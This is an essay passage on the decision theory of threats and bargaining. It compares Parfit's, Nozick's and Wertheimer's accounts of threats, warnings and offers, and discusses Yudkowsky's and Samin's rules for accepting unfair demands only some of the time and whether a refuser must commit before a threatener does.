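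Parfit compares Gauthier's view with the standard self-interest theory, which judges each act by how much it can be expected to benefit the agent. On both views, one should acquire the useful disposition, and they differ only on whether acting on it is rational. The distinction between acts and commitments explains why comparing the agents' outcomes hasn't settled the argument, since Schwarz can count what happens after a threat is made, while Yudkowsky and Soares can count the threats that a commitment to refuse prevents.

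But some of the philosophers involved thought they were using "irrational" in the same sense. Gauthier said that calling an act irrational meant it should not be performed. Lewis replied that he used the word the same way, and that one should not retaliate. When Gauthier described "rationality" as a technical term in his debate with Parfit, Parfit answered that his own question had been what it is rational to do in the ordinary sense. Someone facing a threat still has to give in or refuse, and knowing that giving in is the best act and refusing is the best commitment doesn't tell her which to do.

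### Why it matters for binding oneself

An agent can simply decide to refuse if it thinks refusal will be rational even when it is costly. If it thinks yielding will be rational in that situation, it will expect to yield, and anyone who understands how it reasons will expect the same. Announcing a refusal policy won't help, so the agent needs something that prevents it from yielding or makes yielding the worse option, such as Schelling's bet with a third party or the drug in the robbery case. Lewis mentions making retaliation automatic or staking one's reputation on retaliating.

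Defenders of standard decision theory can accept that rational agents who can't bind themselves can be exploited in some situations, without concluding that the agents are at fault. Meacham's *Binding and Its Consequences* (2009) discusses this view, held by the philosophers Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne. In their example, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one at a time. Each piece is worth eating, but God will expel her from Eden if she takes infinitely many. Under standard decision theory, she should accept every piece. If she could bind herself, she would take some finite number and stay in Eden.

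Meacham doesn't think agents' inability to bind themselves excuses a theory that leads them to disaster. He also describes a case where being able to bind herself doesn't help a CDT agent. Someone predicts the agent's choice before she is born and rewards her according to the prediction. Nothing she does can affect the prediction, so CDT gives her no reason to bind herself. The same is true of a target who can bind herself only after a blackmailer has predicted her response.

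Binding devices can also be expensive, or fail to hold someone who wants to get out of them. A government that has pledged not to pay ransoms can usually still pay, and some governments have abandoned such pledges under pressure.

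## Telling threats from warnings, prices and ordinary offers

An agent that refuses to yield to threats has to recognise them, and the wording is little help. "One more step and you're dead" is a threat if the speaker has a gun, but a warning if he has noticed a loose rock overhead. As the philosopher Scott Anderson notes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "your money or your life" might come from a robber or from a company selling a life-saving drug. An agent that refused to yield to anything worded this way would ignore the warning about the rock and turn down the offer of the drug.

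Parfit calls a declaration a warning if carrying it out would hurt only the hearer, and a threat if it would hurt the speaker as well.

Defenders of refusal on the discussion site LessWrong ask whether the other side would carry out the harm even if it knew you would ignore the threat of it. If it would, refusing won't prevent the harm. If it wouldn't, it is acting in the hope that you'll yield, and a known refusal can prevent the harm. Mikhail Samin, who defended a version of refusal there, gave the example of a tenant who pays rent. If the tenant stopped paying, the landlord would evict him and let the flat to someone else. This is in the landlord's interest whatever the tenant's policy on threats, so the tenant should pay.

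The philosopher Robert Nozick looked at the speaker's reasons instead. In his influential essay *Coercion* (1969), an employer announces that the business will close if the workers vote for a union. A lecture handout on the essay, also titled *Coercion* (2026), sorts the example into four cases:

- The employer would rather stay open, but commits to closing in order to deter the vote. This is a threat.
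- The employer doesn't mind either way, and announces the closure in order to deter the vote. This is also a threat.
- The employer would really prefer to close, and says so in the hope of deterring the vote. Nozick leans towards calling this a warning, but it is open to dispute.
- The employer would prefer to close, and only wants the workers to know. This is a warning.

Nozick counts the indifferent employer as making a threat, but Parfit doesn't, because closing wouldn't make the employer worse off. In the disputed case, the wish to influence the vote explains the announcement but not the closure. The handout compares this to a teacher who tells a lazy student that he will fail, hoping to make him work. The teacher would fail him anyway, so the student gains nothing by ignoring her. The counterfactual test gives the same answer as Nozick here, and that answer seems right for a refuser,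 who cares more about what will happen than about why someone mentioned it.

### Where the tests disagree

The table applies Parfit's test and the counterfactual test to some common cases.

| Case | Would following through be worse for the other side? | Would it happen to a known refuser? |
|---|---|---|
| Lender who will repossess a house | Usually not, since it recovers money | Yes, once it has made the loan |
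| Landlord with another tenant waiting | No | Yes |
| Falling boulder | It has nothing to lose | Yes |
| Charging animal | Perhaps, since it may get hurt | Yes |
| State that punishes crime | Yes, in the single case | Yes, because others are watching |
| Seller with a final price | Yes, if a lower price would still be profitable | Depends on the other customers |
| Nuclear retaliation | Yes | Perhaps only if the country has bound itself |

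In a sense, repossession does depend on the bank expecting the borrower to comply with its demands, because it wouldn't have lent him the money if it had known he would ignore them. But a borrower known to ignore such demands avoids repossession only by never getting the house. An agent that treats debt collection as a threat can't borrow, which is why Parfit wanted threat-ignorers to be trustworthy as well.

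Whether repossession is a threat can also depend on house prices. If they have collapsed, the lender might recover more by accepting smaller payments than by selling the house. Repossession would then be worse for both sides, which makes it a threat by Parfit's definition, unless the lender also counts the effect on its other borrowers.

The same question of what to count arises with criminal punishment. Trials and prisons are expensive, so punishing one offender usually costs the state more than letting him go. Samin accepted that it makes sense to jail people to stop them from committing more crimes, but argued that punishment meant only to deter wouldn't work on smarter agents. Another participant objected that the state still has an interest in punishing an offender, to discourage everyone else. If so, someone who ignores the law as a matter of policy will still go to prison.

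Once wider effects count, though, a protection racket also passes, because burning down a refuser's shop frightens other shopkeepers into paying. Neither test can distinguish the racketeer from the police. The obvious difference is that the state demands that people leave others alone, while the racketeer demands money he has no right to. Drawing that distinction requires a judgement about what people are entitled to, which neither test includes.

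A seller's final price raises a similar problem. Suppose a carpet is worth $300 to the seller and $600 to the buyer, and the seller insists on $500. If the seller turns down $400, both lose a profitable trade, so by Parfit's definition his refusal to go lower is a threat. Parfit accepts this sort of result, since one of his threat-fulfillers refuses to cooperate unless he gets the largest share. But a shop may turn down $400 even from someone who will never pay more, because other customers would want the same discount. A buyer who resents the price can treat it as a committed demand, but whether $500 is excessive depends on what counts as a fair share, and bargainers may disagree about that. Mistakes do less harm here, though. A buyer who walks away loses a gain of $100, whereas someone who stands in front of a boulder on principle may lose his life.

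Nuclear deterrence also fits the definition of a threat, since retaliation would be worse for both sides and Parfit explicitly includes defensive threats. An aggressor who ignored all threats would therefore ignore this one and attack. Yudkowsky recommends both refusing threats and making deterrent commitments, and commenters on LessWrong noticed the tension. One suspected that people call their own commitments deterrence and their enemies' blackmail. He also pointed out that decision theory can't rely on morality to distinguish the two, because it is supposed to work for agents with any goals. An agent that refuses extortionists but expects aggressors to respect its deterrent needs some view of what the situation would be if neither side were pressuring the other.

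### What would have happened otherwise

On Nozick's account, someone is coerced only if they give in, at least partly to make the announced consequence less likely, so someone who never gives in can be threatened but not coerced. Nozick tells threats from offers by comparing the proposal with the "normal or natural or expected course of events", which later philosophers call the baseline. A threat would leave the recipient worse off than the baseline, and an offer wouldn't.

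Any such proposal has two halves, one for each choice the recipient might make, and Anderson compares the half the recipient likes less with what normally happens. A robber who will hurt a passer-by if she keeps her valuables is making a threat, because people who keep their valuables don't normally get hurt. A travel agent who won't provide a holiday unless the customer pays is making an offer, because people don't normally get free holidays. Proposals that combine a reward for complying with a harm for refusing, which philosophers call "throffers", count as threats by this method.

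"Normal" can mean what usually happens or what ought to happen. In one of Nozick's examples, a slave owner who regularly beats a slave proposes to spare him today's beating if he does some task. This is an offer compared with what usually happens but a threat compared with what ought to happen, and Nozick thinks most of us would call it a threat.

*Power conferring legal rules as coercive offers?* discusses another example, in which a drug supplier who usually sells an addict a dose for $20 one day demands that the addict also perform some disagreeable task. If the supplier ought not to sell drugs at all, withholding the dose leaves the addict no worse off than he should be. But Nozick suggests that the new demand is a threat, because the addict can usually buy the dose for $20 alone. When what usually happens differs from what ought to happen, Nozick uses whichever baseline the recipient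 prefers. The slave would prefer the baseline without beatings, and the addict would prefer the one with the usual sale.

Other philosophers found this unsatisfactory. *Coercion* (2026), the next handout in the same series, gives Harry Frankfurt's objection that a merchant who raises his prices leaves his customers worse off than before, but is only making a poorer offer. The handout on Nozick makes a similar objection about the drug supplier, whose terms have arguably just changed. Michael Gorr wanted the recipient's preferences always to matter, even when the usual and the proper course of events coincide. Anderson replies that workers would prefer to be paid for doing nothing, so on Gorr's view an employer who says he will fire them for shirking seems to be making a coercive threat.

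Alan Wertheimer, whose book on coercion Anderson treats as the standard work, uses a moral baseline. A proposal is a threat if the speaker will make the recipient worse off than she ought to be, which often means violating her rights. It is coercive only if she also has no reasonable choice but to give in. This works well for the slave owner and the merchant, but the hard cases then depend on a theory of rights. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion* gives the example of someone who could rescue a drowning woman easily and safely, but demands an exorbitant price. If she has no right to be rescued, he isn't threatening her, however much he asks.

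Most of these philosophers want to know when someone has been wronged, or when a victim isn't responsible for what he did, while a refuser wants to know whether refusing will prevent harm. If the slave owner beats people out of habit, he will beat a known refuser too, so refusing gains the slave nothing, even though the proposal wrongs him. But if the owner beats the slave only to have something to bargain with, a reputation for refusing might remove his reason for the beatings.

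This makes it risky for a refuser to take the usual course of events as the baseline. An extortionist could make some harm routine and then offer to stop it for a fee. The philosopher David Zimmerman describes a related case, in which an employer prevents anyone from building boats on an island and then offers a destitute man stranded there a pittance for his work. The pay would improve the man's situation, as an ordinary offer would, but Zimmerman calls the offer coercive because he compares it with the situation the man would be in without the employer's interference. Anderson thinks any coercion lies in blocking the boats, and that the dispute may be mostly about words. A refuser doesn't have to decide whether to call the offer coercive, but does need to know whether the person making it is also blocking the alternatives.

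### Threats in disguise

If refusers ignore threats but respond to everything else, a threatener has a reason to look like something else. Wei Dai, who originated updateless decision theory, raised this problem with Samin. Samin had said that an agent should treat a stone with "Threat" written on it like any other threatener, even if nothing the agent does seems to affect the stone, and that an agent who knows nothing about a threatener's payoffs should not give in. Dai replied that together these rules seem to tell a driver not to swerve when a boulder rolls towards him. The driver should obviously swerve, and also for a charging animal that isn't intelligent enough to reason about his policy. But then other agents have an incentive to make themselves look like part of nature, or to avoid thinking about how their targets will respond.

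Samin answered that by a stone he had meant a player with fixed behaviour in a game with known payoffs. A driver should swerve to avoid a real boulder that fell by itself, but not one that somebody set rolling to make drivers swerve. This applies even if that person expected drivers in general to get out of the way and never thought about this one. People seem to make a similar distinction in ultimatum-game experiments, where they are more forgiving of a low offer that nobody chose.

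The reply identifies the right fact to look for, but it combines two ideas that can conflict. Samin also said that an agent should swerve if giving in has no effect on how many boulders it faces. Suppose a species of animal evolved to charge because its rivals usually backed off. In a sense, the charge exists because others yielded, but a hiker who stands her ground won't change how the species behaves. She should get out of the way, because for her the effect of her policy matters more than the origin of the charge.

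Even when the origin matters, the target may not be able to discover it. Suppose the target can't tell natural boulders from man-made ones, and that a known refusal would deter everyone who makes them. With the payoffs of the running example, refusing is worthwhile only if it prevents more than 60 percent of the encounters, so disguising a threat as a natural boulder can work as long as threats make up less than 60 percent of the boulders that look natural. The disguise becomes less useful as more threateners adopt it.

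A participant in the discussion with Dai and Samin suggested that a threatener needn't become a boulder if it can send a minion with no authority to discuss terms. He thought companies often do this with customer service staff, whose job is to send people away with nothing and never pass a complaint upwards. The employee can't offer more, and would say the same to anyone. Another participant replied that the agent to consider is whoever sent the minion and stands to benefit. That seems right, but refusing deters the sender only if the sender finds out, and a company that never hears about failed calls has no reason to change its instructions.

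A threatener can disguise a threat most thoroughly by changing what it wants. In the running example, the threatener loses 2 by carrying out a threat. If it altered itself to enjoy the destruction and gain 1 instead, its threat would become a warning by Parfit's definition. The threat would also pass a simple version of the counterfactual test, because the threatener would now carry it out even against a known refuser. Schelling's house buyer did something similar when he made his bet, since he could then truthfully say that he would rather lose the house than pay more.

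Samin asks the question about the agent as it was before the change. By its original preferences, the threatener still expects to lose 2 whenever the target refuses, so altering itself is worthwhile only if the target will yield more than one time in three. If the target is known to refuse altered threateners too, the threatener has no reason to make the change. The tenant's case for paying rent therefore depends on Samin's explicit assumption that the landlord hasn't altered his own preferences to make eviction attractive.

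This extends the counterfactual test to the moment when someone decided to become dangerous, and it handles the house buyer well. It gives less protection against a threatener who became dangerous long ago with other victims in mind and will now do the harm whatever the target's policy. The origins of human preferences are also hard to trace. A landlord may dislike late-paying tenants because he has learned that being strict gets him paid, without ever having decided to feel that way.

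### A built-in test for exploitation

Kokotajlo's proposed agent, with its rule against being exploited, would have to make all these judgements itself. He imagined giving it a classifier that estimates how far each situation the agent considers would count as being exploited. The agent could then rule out any action that scored too high, or treat being exploited as an enormous loss when weighing its options. Kokotajlo suspected that the two designs might be equivalent, but wasn't sure.

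An agent that treats exploitation as a large loss could behave very differently from one that rules out exploitative actions when the classifier is uncertain. Suppose a deal is worth 5 to the first agent, and being exploited counts as a loss of 1,000. The agent will turn the deal down if there is more than a 0.5 percent chance that it is exploitative, a standard that would lead it to reject most mortgages. An agent that ruled out only the actions it thought at least 90 percent likely to be exploitative would accept nearly all ordinary deals, but it would also accept some that it thought were probably exploitative.

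Kokotajlo recognised that the classifier might miss demands that ought to count as exploitation, or might be so clumsy that the agent does badly in other ways, such as by refusing good deals. The missed cases are more dangerous than an average error rate suggests. If a classifier catches 999 out of 1,000 kinds of exploitation, an adversary who finds the remaining kind can use it every time.

Kokotajlo thought the problem might still be manageable. An agent whose adversaries are far more intelligent, or can simulate it in detail and search for loopholes, is probably in serious trouble whatever rule it follows. The agent could also treat the search itself as exploitation. If it learned that someone had simulated it to design a proposal its classifier would pass, it would reject the proposal for that reason. Such an adversary could then succeed only if the agent didn't know about the simulation.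 Kokotajlo wanted the classifier to reject anything even vaguely resembling this tactic, but a rule that broad might also catch an honest seller who had studied a customer carefully to make an offer she would like.

He also suggested letting the agent revise its idea of exploitation through moral and philosophical reasoning, as courts reinterpret a constitution. The agent would check that reasoning with its current exploitation classifier, so that nobody could argue it into dropping its defences. This could help with new forms of exploitation but might also preserve old mistakes. An agent that wrongly classed repaying debts as exploitation might reject the argument that would correct it, because accepting it would lead the agent to pay.

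## Accepting unfair demands only some of the time

A target can deter threats without refusing every time. In the running example, a threat is worth making only if the target yields more than one time in three. A target that yields 30 percent of the time therefore deters the same threatener as one that never yields, and it suffers less if somebody threatens it anyway.

Yudkowsky built a bargaining rule on this idea in *Planecrash*, a work of online fiction. Children in an invented society play the ultimatum game with twelve sweets. If the proposer wants to keep seven instead of six, the older children advise accepting slightly less than six times in seven. The proposer then gets slightly less than 7 × 6/7 = 6 sweets on average, which is less than an even split would have given them. If the proposer wants eight, the other child should accept slightly less than six times in eight, with a slightly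 larger margin so that the proposer gets less on average by asking for eight than by asking for seven. Samin extended the rule to threats and to games such as Chicken.

### The formula

The rule uses three payoffs, all of them to the side making the demand. It gets D if the target accepts, F under the fair division, and B if the deal fails. If the target accepts with probability p, the demand brings pD + (1 − p)B on average. This is less than F when

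p < (F − B)/(D − B).

The target accepts with a probability just under this limit. At exactly the limit, the other side would do equally well by being fair or unfair, and so would have no reason to be fair.

For a plain threat, the fair outcome is that nobody makes one, so F is 0. The threatener gains G if the threat succeeds and loses C by carrying it out if it fails, so B is −C. The limit becomes C/(G + C), which is the threshold from the original argument for refusal.

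In the $10 ultimatum game, with an even split as the fair division, F is 5 and B is 0, so the limit is 5/D. The responder accepts a demand for $6 just under five times in six, and a demand for $9 just under five times in nine. A comment on *Acausal Trade and the Ultimatum Game* derives the same limit by finding the best offer for a proposer who knows the responder's odds. In *Ultimatum Game*, Yudkowsky (2016) suggested raising 5/D to the power of 1.01 to get a definite number. The proposer's average payoff then falls slightly as the demand rises, from $5 for a fair offer to about $4.97 for a $9 demand.

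In Samin's version of Chicken, a driver who goes straight while the other swerves gets 5, and the one who swerves loses 1. Each loses 100 in a crash. Samin's fair arrangement is to toss a coin over who swerves, which gives each driver 2 on average. If the other driver has committed to going straight, the target should swerve at most (2 + 100)/(5 + 100) of the time, or a little over 97 percent. If the target swerves 97 percent of the time, the other driver gets 1.85 on average, slightly less than from the coin toss. Samin uses the same odds whether or not the other driver committed first.

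The table shows what the target can expect once a demand has arrived.

| Demand | Limit on accepting | Target always yields | Target accepts at the limit | Target always refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $6 out of $10 | 83% | 4 | 3.33 | 0 |
| $9 out of $10 | 56% | 1 | 0.56 | 0 |
| Samin's Chicken | 97% | −1 | −3.83 | −100 |
| Threat in the running example | 33% | −4 | −8 | −10 |

The table leaves out how many demands each kind of target receives, and only for that reason does always yielding look best in every row. A well-informed proposer demands $9 from someone who always yields, and $5 from someone who follows either of the other policies. Flat refusal and probabilistic acceptance give the same result against an opponent who knows the policy and responds to incentives, but different results when an opponent makes an excessive demand anyway.

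### Why not simply refuse?

People who are trying to be fair can still demand too much. Suppose the proposer believes $5.50 is her fair share, perhaps because she did more of the work, while the responder believes in an even split. If the responder rejects everything below $5, both get nothing because of a 50-cent disagreement. Under the probabilistic rule, he accepts about 91 percent of the time. Yudkowsky pointed out that always refusing unfair offers would prevent a deal even between two agents whose estimates of the fair share differed by a cent.

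In *Planecrash*, the children go on to play a game in which one may have to work harder than the other, and nobody can measure the effort exactly. They sometimes reject an offer after rolling a die, but the child who made it doesn't take this as a punishment, because everyone knows and follows the rule. The rule is meant to ensure that neither side can gain by distorting its estimate of what is fair. A passage quoted in *Probabilistic Negotiation* explains that the rule "isn't about retaliation".

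The limit is the highest acceptance rate that does this, and lower rates would work too. One reader of Samin's proposal had independently thought of accepting each offer with a probability equal to the share offered. The proposer still does best by offering half, but the responder would accept $4 only 40 percent of the time instead of 83, and $1 only 10 percent of the time instead of about 55. Those lower rates destroy much more value when the disagreement is honest.

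Even under the gentlest version of the rule, the two sides together expect only about $8.30 out of a possible $10 after an offer of $4. Yudkowsky proposed the rule in response to a proof by another researcher, Stuart Armstrong, that every bargaining method that never wastes anything gives agents some incentive to lie about what they want. Nothing is wasted when neither side could do better without the other doing worse. Yudkowsky accepted a little waste to remove a similar incentive to lie about what is fair.

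The gentleness of Yudkowsky's curve is also a drawback, because it only weakly deters unfair demands. A proposer who demands $9 from a responder who always refuses unfair offers gives up a certain $5. Against Yudkowsky's curve, she gives up only about three cents on average, so overestimating her chance of success by one percentage point would make the demand look worthwhile. A comment on *Probabilistic Negotiation* similarly objects that publishing a set of odds can't get a better offer out of a rational opponent than a fixed minimum would, and gives an over-optimistic one an excuse to try a low offer. A spiteful proposer might also prefer to demand $9. The demand costs the responder almost $4.50 on average, so even a cent's worth of pleasure from each dollar he lost would outweigh her own loss.

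The responder can fix this by staying further below the limit. If he accepts a $6 demand 75 percent of the time, making that demand costs the proposer 50 cents on average. The responder's own average falls from $3.33 to $3, which is a modest loss for creating an incentive the proposer will notice.

### Why stop at half?

F need not be half the sum. A responder could declare that $9 is his fair share, leaving $1 for the proposer, and accept lower offers so rarely that the proposer expects less than $1 from making one. He would accept an even split slightly less than one time in five. A best-responding proposer would then give him the $9. The comment on *Acausal Trade and the Ultimatum Game* also notes that a responder can use the same method to extract almost any amount short of the whole sum.

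This fails against a proposer who follows the rule herself. If she considers $5 fair, she meets his demand for $9 just under five times in nine and otherwise makes an offer he is almost sure to reject. He then earns slightly less than $5 on average, so he has no reason to inflate his claim. The rule therefore also protects proposers who use it.

It is harder to explain why a proposer should give in to the responder's odds at all. The LessWrong discussion *Isn't it a threat to reject unfair offers in the Ultimatum Game?* (2026) describes a proposer who plans to offer $1 and hears that the responder will leave them both with nothing unless she offers $5. Doing so would hurt them both, and its purpose is to change her offer, so it fits Parfit's definition of a threat. If agents should ignore threats, it seems she should ignore this one and offer $1.

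The participants didn't settle whether the responder's policy counts as a threat. Some wanted to reserve the word "threat" for consequences that the wider culture regards as illegitimate. Another was willing to call the policy a threat and concluded that making threats, and sometimes giving in to them, can be right.

A comment on *Review Planecrash* suggests a more useful definition: refusing to respond to threats means ensuring that, on average, the other player gets no more than is fair. The proposer can then offer $5 without giving in, as long as she agrees that $5 is the responder's fair share. If she thinks his share is $1, she should resist his policy as she would any other excessive demand. The definition is consistent, but what counts as giving in depends on F, which the rule takes as given. Yudkowsky acknowledged that nobody had derived a solution of this kind from basic principles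 of decision-making.

### Knowing the other side's payoffs

An agent that accepts unfair demands some of the time needs a fairly good estimate of what a demand is worth to the other side, while an agent that always refuses doesn't. Suppose the target in the running example yields one time in three because it believes the threatener loses 2 when a threat fails. If the threatener actually loses only 0.5, it gains 1 per threat on average, whereas it would lose 0.5 per threat against a target that always refused.

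The threatener can exploit this by exaggerating how much it would lose if its threat failed, because the target can safely yield more often when that loss seems larger. If a threatener that would lose 2 convinces the target that it would lose 10, the target yields up to 71 percent of the time, and the threatener gains about 2.3 on average. The threatener must still convince the target that it would follow through. In a sale, a buyer could likewise pretend that he would be desperate without the deal.

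If a target knows nothing about the threatener's payoffs, Samin advises it never to give in. If it has partial information, it should give in rarely enough to be certain of not encouraging the threat, which means refusing more often the more uncertain it is. For example, if it knows only that the threatener would lose between 0.5 and 2, it should give in no more than about 11 percent of the time.

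Estimates are much easier in most sales, where money is a reasonable measure of what both sides want, than when the other side is a kidnapper or a hostile state. Sometimes no acceptance rate is low enough to deter the demand. For the earlier hostage-taker who values publicity at 3, the formula gives a negative probability.

The other side also has to know which kind of agent it is facing. Yudkowsky considers a population with some "doves", who accept low offers more often than the rule allows. Suppose most responders accept an offer of $3 with 70 percent probability, so that it earns the proposer $4.90 on average. Doves accept it 90 percent of the time, which raises the average to $6.30. If the proposer can't tell them apart, offering $3 earns more than an even split once more than one responder in 14 is a dove.

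Everyone else then has to refuse more often to make up for the doves. If half the population are doves, the others must accept a $3 offer less than about 53 percent of the time to keep low offers unprofitable. Once doves make up more than about 79 percent, low offers are profitable even if everyone else rejects them all. As with flat refusal, an agent that threateners can't recognise is safe only if enough other targets refuse too.

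### Proving that the dice are real

*Probabilistic Negotiation* also describes a real attempt to use the rule. Before a performance review, an employee who ran a risk analytics team at a financial technology company told his boss how likely he was to stay, depending on his rating. He would certainly stay if he received the highest rating, but the chance fell to 90 percent for an average rating, 70 percent for a below-average one, and 50 percent if the company put him on a performance improvement plan. He received an average rating, rolled a 6 on a ten-sided die, and stayed.

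His boss didn't see the roll, which the employee had wanted to keep private because a bad result would have given the company more notice than necessary that he was job-hunting. He did offer to use a random number generator and give his boss a hash of its starting number, a scrambled version that would let the boss check later that he hadn't changed it. The boss didn't think that was necessary. A careful boss would also have wanted to contribute a number of his own, since otherwise the employee could have tried starting numbers until one gave the answer he wanted.

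The story shows that someone can use the rule without causing offence, at least in an office where people work with probabilities. One commenter warned that elsewhere it could earn an employee a lasting reputation for playing tricky games. The story doesn't show that the odds influenced the employee's rating. The company would have done better to give him an average rating if that saved it more than about a ninth of what it gained by keeping him on at the top rating, and he presumably couldn't know whether it saved that much.

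Rolling dice in secret causes problems for both sides. A target that rolls a refusal can quietly roll again, and a threatener who suspects this will expect it to yield more often than it claims. A proposer whose offer fails can't tell whether she was unlucky or whether the responder was angry and never rolled. An agent that faces many similar demands could publish a record of its responses to show roughly how often it yields, but this doesn't help in a one-off case.

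Even if the other player can see the dice, that doesn't guarantee the agent will act on the result. In Samin's Chicken, the target swerves 97 times in 100 and has to crash the other three times, although it could still swerve and lose only 1. Randomizing therefore makes costly refusals rarer but leaves open the old question of whether it is rational to carry them out.

Deciding at random also looks bad when other people's lives are at stake. One of Samin's readers asked how anyone could announce such a policy without being accused of gambling with lives, and another suggested being unpredictable instead, as nuclear powers often are. But then the threatener has to guess how likely the target is to give in, and if it guesses too high, it will make the threat. Samin accepted that in some real situations it might be better never to give in to certain kinds of threats, and to say so openly.

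### Repeated offers

The rule assumes that a rejected offer ends the negotiation. If the proposer can try again, she can exploit a responder who judges every offer separately. With $10 to divide, she first demands $9, and if he rejects that, she demands $8, then $7, and so on down to $5. He accepts each demand with a probability just under the rule's limit. They always reach a deal, and he never gets more than half. On average she gets about $8.33 and he gets $1.67.

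Samin pointed out that a proposer can still profit from an unfair demand even if the responder resolves to accept only a fair offer after rejecting an unfair one. She can open by demanding $9, which he accepts about half the time, and offer an even split if he refuses. She then gets $9 about half the time and $5 otherwise, so she averages about $7 and he averages about $3.

In both cases the responder wrongly sets B at 0, as though the proposer would get nothing if he refused. If she can fall back on an even split, a refusal leaves her with $5, so B is 5 and the formula gives a limit of (5 − 5)/(9 − 5), which is zero. The responder should therefore reject every unfair offer until the proposer has no more offers to make.

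Samin's practical advice is much the same. If the other side seems likely to improve its offer after a rejection, the responder should reject the first one, explain the rule, and make clear that the next unfair offer will be the last. Alternatively, he can haggle as usual, rejecting every offer and making counteroffers until the other side won't go any further, and only then decide at random whether to accept. This works if he can tell when an offer is final, but a proposer has good reason to say that an offer is final when it isn't.

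Similar tricks can work with several targets. In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, Yudkowsky (2013) proposed an earlier scheme in which a bargainer settles for progressively worse deals as long as the other side does worse too. He noted that the scheme must account for the other side's other opportunities. For example, a seller might respond to an unfairly low price by selling only half as many paperclips, but this achieves nothing if the buyer can get the other half next door on the same terms.

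*What Slips the Mind Stalls the Deal* (2025) describes a similar pattern in a formal model of bargaining. A proposer knows when the deadline has arrived, but the absent-minded person she is bargaining with doesn't. In one equilibrium, she keeps making the offer she prefers, and he accepts or rejects it at random. She considers making the offer he prefers only in the final period, to save the deal. He randomises for a different reason from Yudkowsky's responder, since he is weighing an immediate deal against the chance of a better one later. But the proposer behaves as one would expect of anyone who can repeat a demand without penalty to someone who sometimes accepts.

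Refusing to reopen talks would prevent all this, but it would also prevent some good deals. A seller might turn to her next-best buyer, find that he pays less than she expected, and come back with a better offer. Either side might learn something new about what the goods are worth. One of Samin's readers raised these cases and couldn't find a strategy that allowed for them without being exploitable, because the responder often can't tell whether a new offer reflects new information or is a bargaining tactic. Samin's suggestions don't solve this problem.

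The formula shows that an agent that wants to stay open to honest second offers has to reject unfair first demands more often. Suppose that one in five rejected $9 demands leads to new talks that end in an even split. The proposer then expects $1 from a rejection, and the limit on accepting her demand falls from 56 to 50 percent. If half of the rejections lead to new talks, the limit falls to about 38 percent.

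### When the target must still usually refuse

In Samin's Chicken, the target can almost always give way because a crash would be terrible for the driver making the demand. Crashing three times in a hundred is enough to make the demand unprofitable. Many threats do much less harm to whoever carries them out. In the running example, where the threatener loses only 2 if the threat fails, the target must refuse slightly more than two times in three.

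The target therefore gets little relief in the cases that most worried critics of refusal, where nothing can deter the threatener. In the running example, the target loses about 8 on average in such a case, compared with 10 if it always refused and 4 if it yielded. Always refusing is better than always yielding only if it prevents more than 60 percent of threats, while the probabilistic policy has to prevent just over half.

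## Whether a refuser must commit before the threatener does

Some threateners cannot be deterred because they committed themselves before they knew anything about the target. This is a problem for the whole case for refusal, which was meant to end the race to commit first. If a refusal policy protects only those who adopt it before the threatener commits, would-be refusers have to join that race too.

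### Two threateners and three targets

In the running example, suppose the threatener can choose between two policies. An unconditional threatener commits, whatever the target is like, to make the threat and to carry it out if the target refuses. A cautious threatener first finds out whether the target would yield, and makes the threat only if it would.

The target can choose among three policies. A yielder always gives in and a refuser never does. A flexible target gives in only to unconditional threateners, because they would have threatened it anyway. The table lists the threatener's payoff first.

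| | Yielder | Refuser | Flexible target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional threatener | 4, −4 | −2, −10 | 4, −4 |
| Cautious threatener | 4, −4 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The flexible target does at least as well as the other two, whichever threatener it meets. It loses 4 against an unconditional threatener, where a refuser would lose 10. It loses nothing against a cautious one, where a yielder would lose 4. A target that took the threatener's policy as fixed would therefore have no reason to choose a different policy.

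But the threatener's policy may depend on the target's. If the threatener knows the target is flexible, it gets 4 by committing unconditionally and nothing by being cautious, so it commits. If it knows the target is a refuser, it would lose 2 by committing, so it stays cautious. The flexible target therefore loses 4, while the refuser loses nothing. Since flexibility was at least as good in both rows, refusing is worthwhile only if it changes what the threatener does.

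The outcome therefore depends on who commits first. If the target visibly commits to refusing before the threatener has chosen, both get 0. If the threatener visibly commits first, the target must lose either 4 or 10, so a best-responding target yields, losing 4 while the threatener gains 4. If neither can see what the other has done, an unconditional threatener may meet a refuser, in which case the threatener loses 2 and the target loses 10, as happened to Schelling's letter writers when their letters crossed.

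Suppose the target must choose blindly between always refusing and always yielding, and its choice won't affect the threatener. Refusing is then better only if the chance of meeting an unconditional threatener is below 0.4, the same limit as before for threats that nothing can deter. If the target could also choose to be flexible, always refusing would never be better than flexibility, and the target would lose 6 more by refusing whenever the threatener was unconditional.

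Most cases lie between full visibility and none. Suppose the threatener sometimes sees the target's policy and responds to it. When it can't see the policy, it commits unconditionally 40 percent of the time. Refusing does better than being flexible if the threatener sees the policy more than about 38 percent of the time. If the threatener always committed unconditionally when it couldn't see the policy, refusing would do better only if it saw the policy more than 60 percent of the time.

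### When a late refusal still works

A target that starts refusing after a threat can still succeed if the threatener has a decision left to make. In Parfit's island case, late refusal worked because the threatener had to keep renewing his threats and had neglected to commit to ignoring a change in his victim.

Suppose a target in the running example has been handing over 4 every month, and one month it refuses. At worst, the threatener carries out that month's threat and the target loses 10. If the threatener then gives up, the target is better off by the third month, because it would otherwise have handed over 12 by then.

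Late refusal can also work against a single threat if the threatener has announced it but can still back out. Once the threatener sees that the target won't yield, it does better by withdrawing the threat than by carrying it out and losing 2. Late refusal may sometimes work even against a binding commitment. After Schelling's house buyer has made his bet, a seller who firmly refuses the low price gives them both a reason to pay the third party to cancel it.

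None of this helps against a device that the threatener has already set and can't stop. If a bomb will go off unless the target pays, the target loses 4 by paying and 10 by refusing, and nothing it does now can change how the threatener set the bomb. A threatener who expects late refusals therefore has a reason to set such a device before the target can respond.

### Why the timing might not matter

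Yudkowsky and Samin think the target's response shouldn't depend on when the other side committed. Yudkowsky says a proposer can't get around his rule for unfair demands by committing earlier. Samin argues that an agent can choose which information to use and when to use it, so it can apply its usual rule to a demand regardless of when it learned of the commitment.

In terms of the table, this is a reason to be a refuser rather than a flexible target. A threatener gains nothing by hurrying to commit against an agent that treats early and late commitments alike. On this view, only flexible targets give threateners a reason to race, because they make an exception for threateners who have already bound themselves.

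The argument works if the threatener can predict the refusal before committing. The target doesn't need to have adopted its policy by then, or even to have thought about threats. But a threatener that can't predict the refusal, or doesn't try, may commit anyway.

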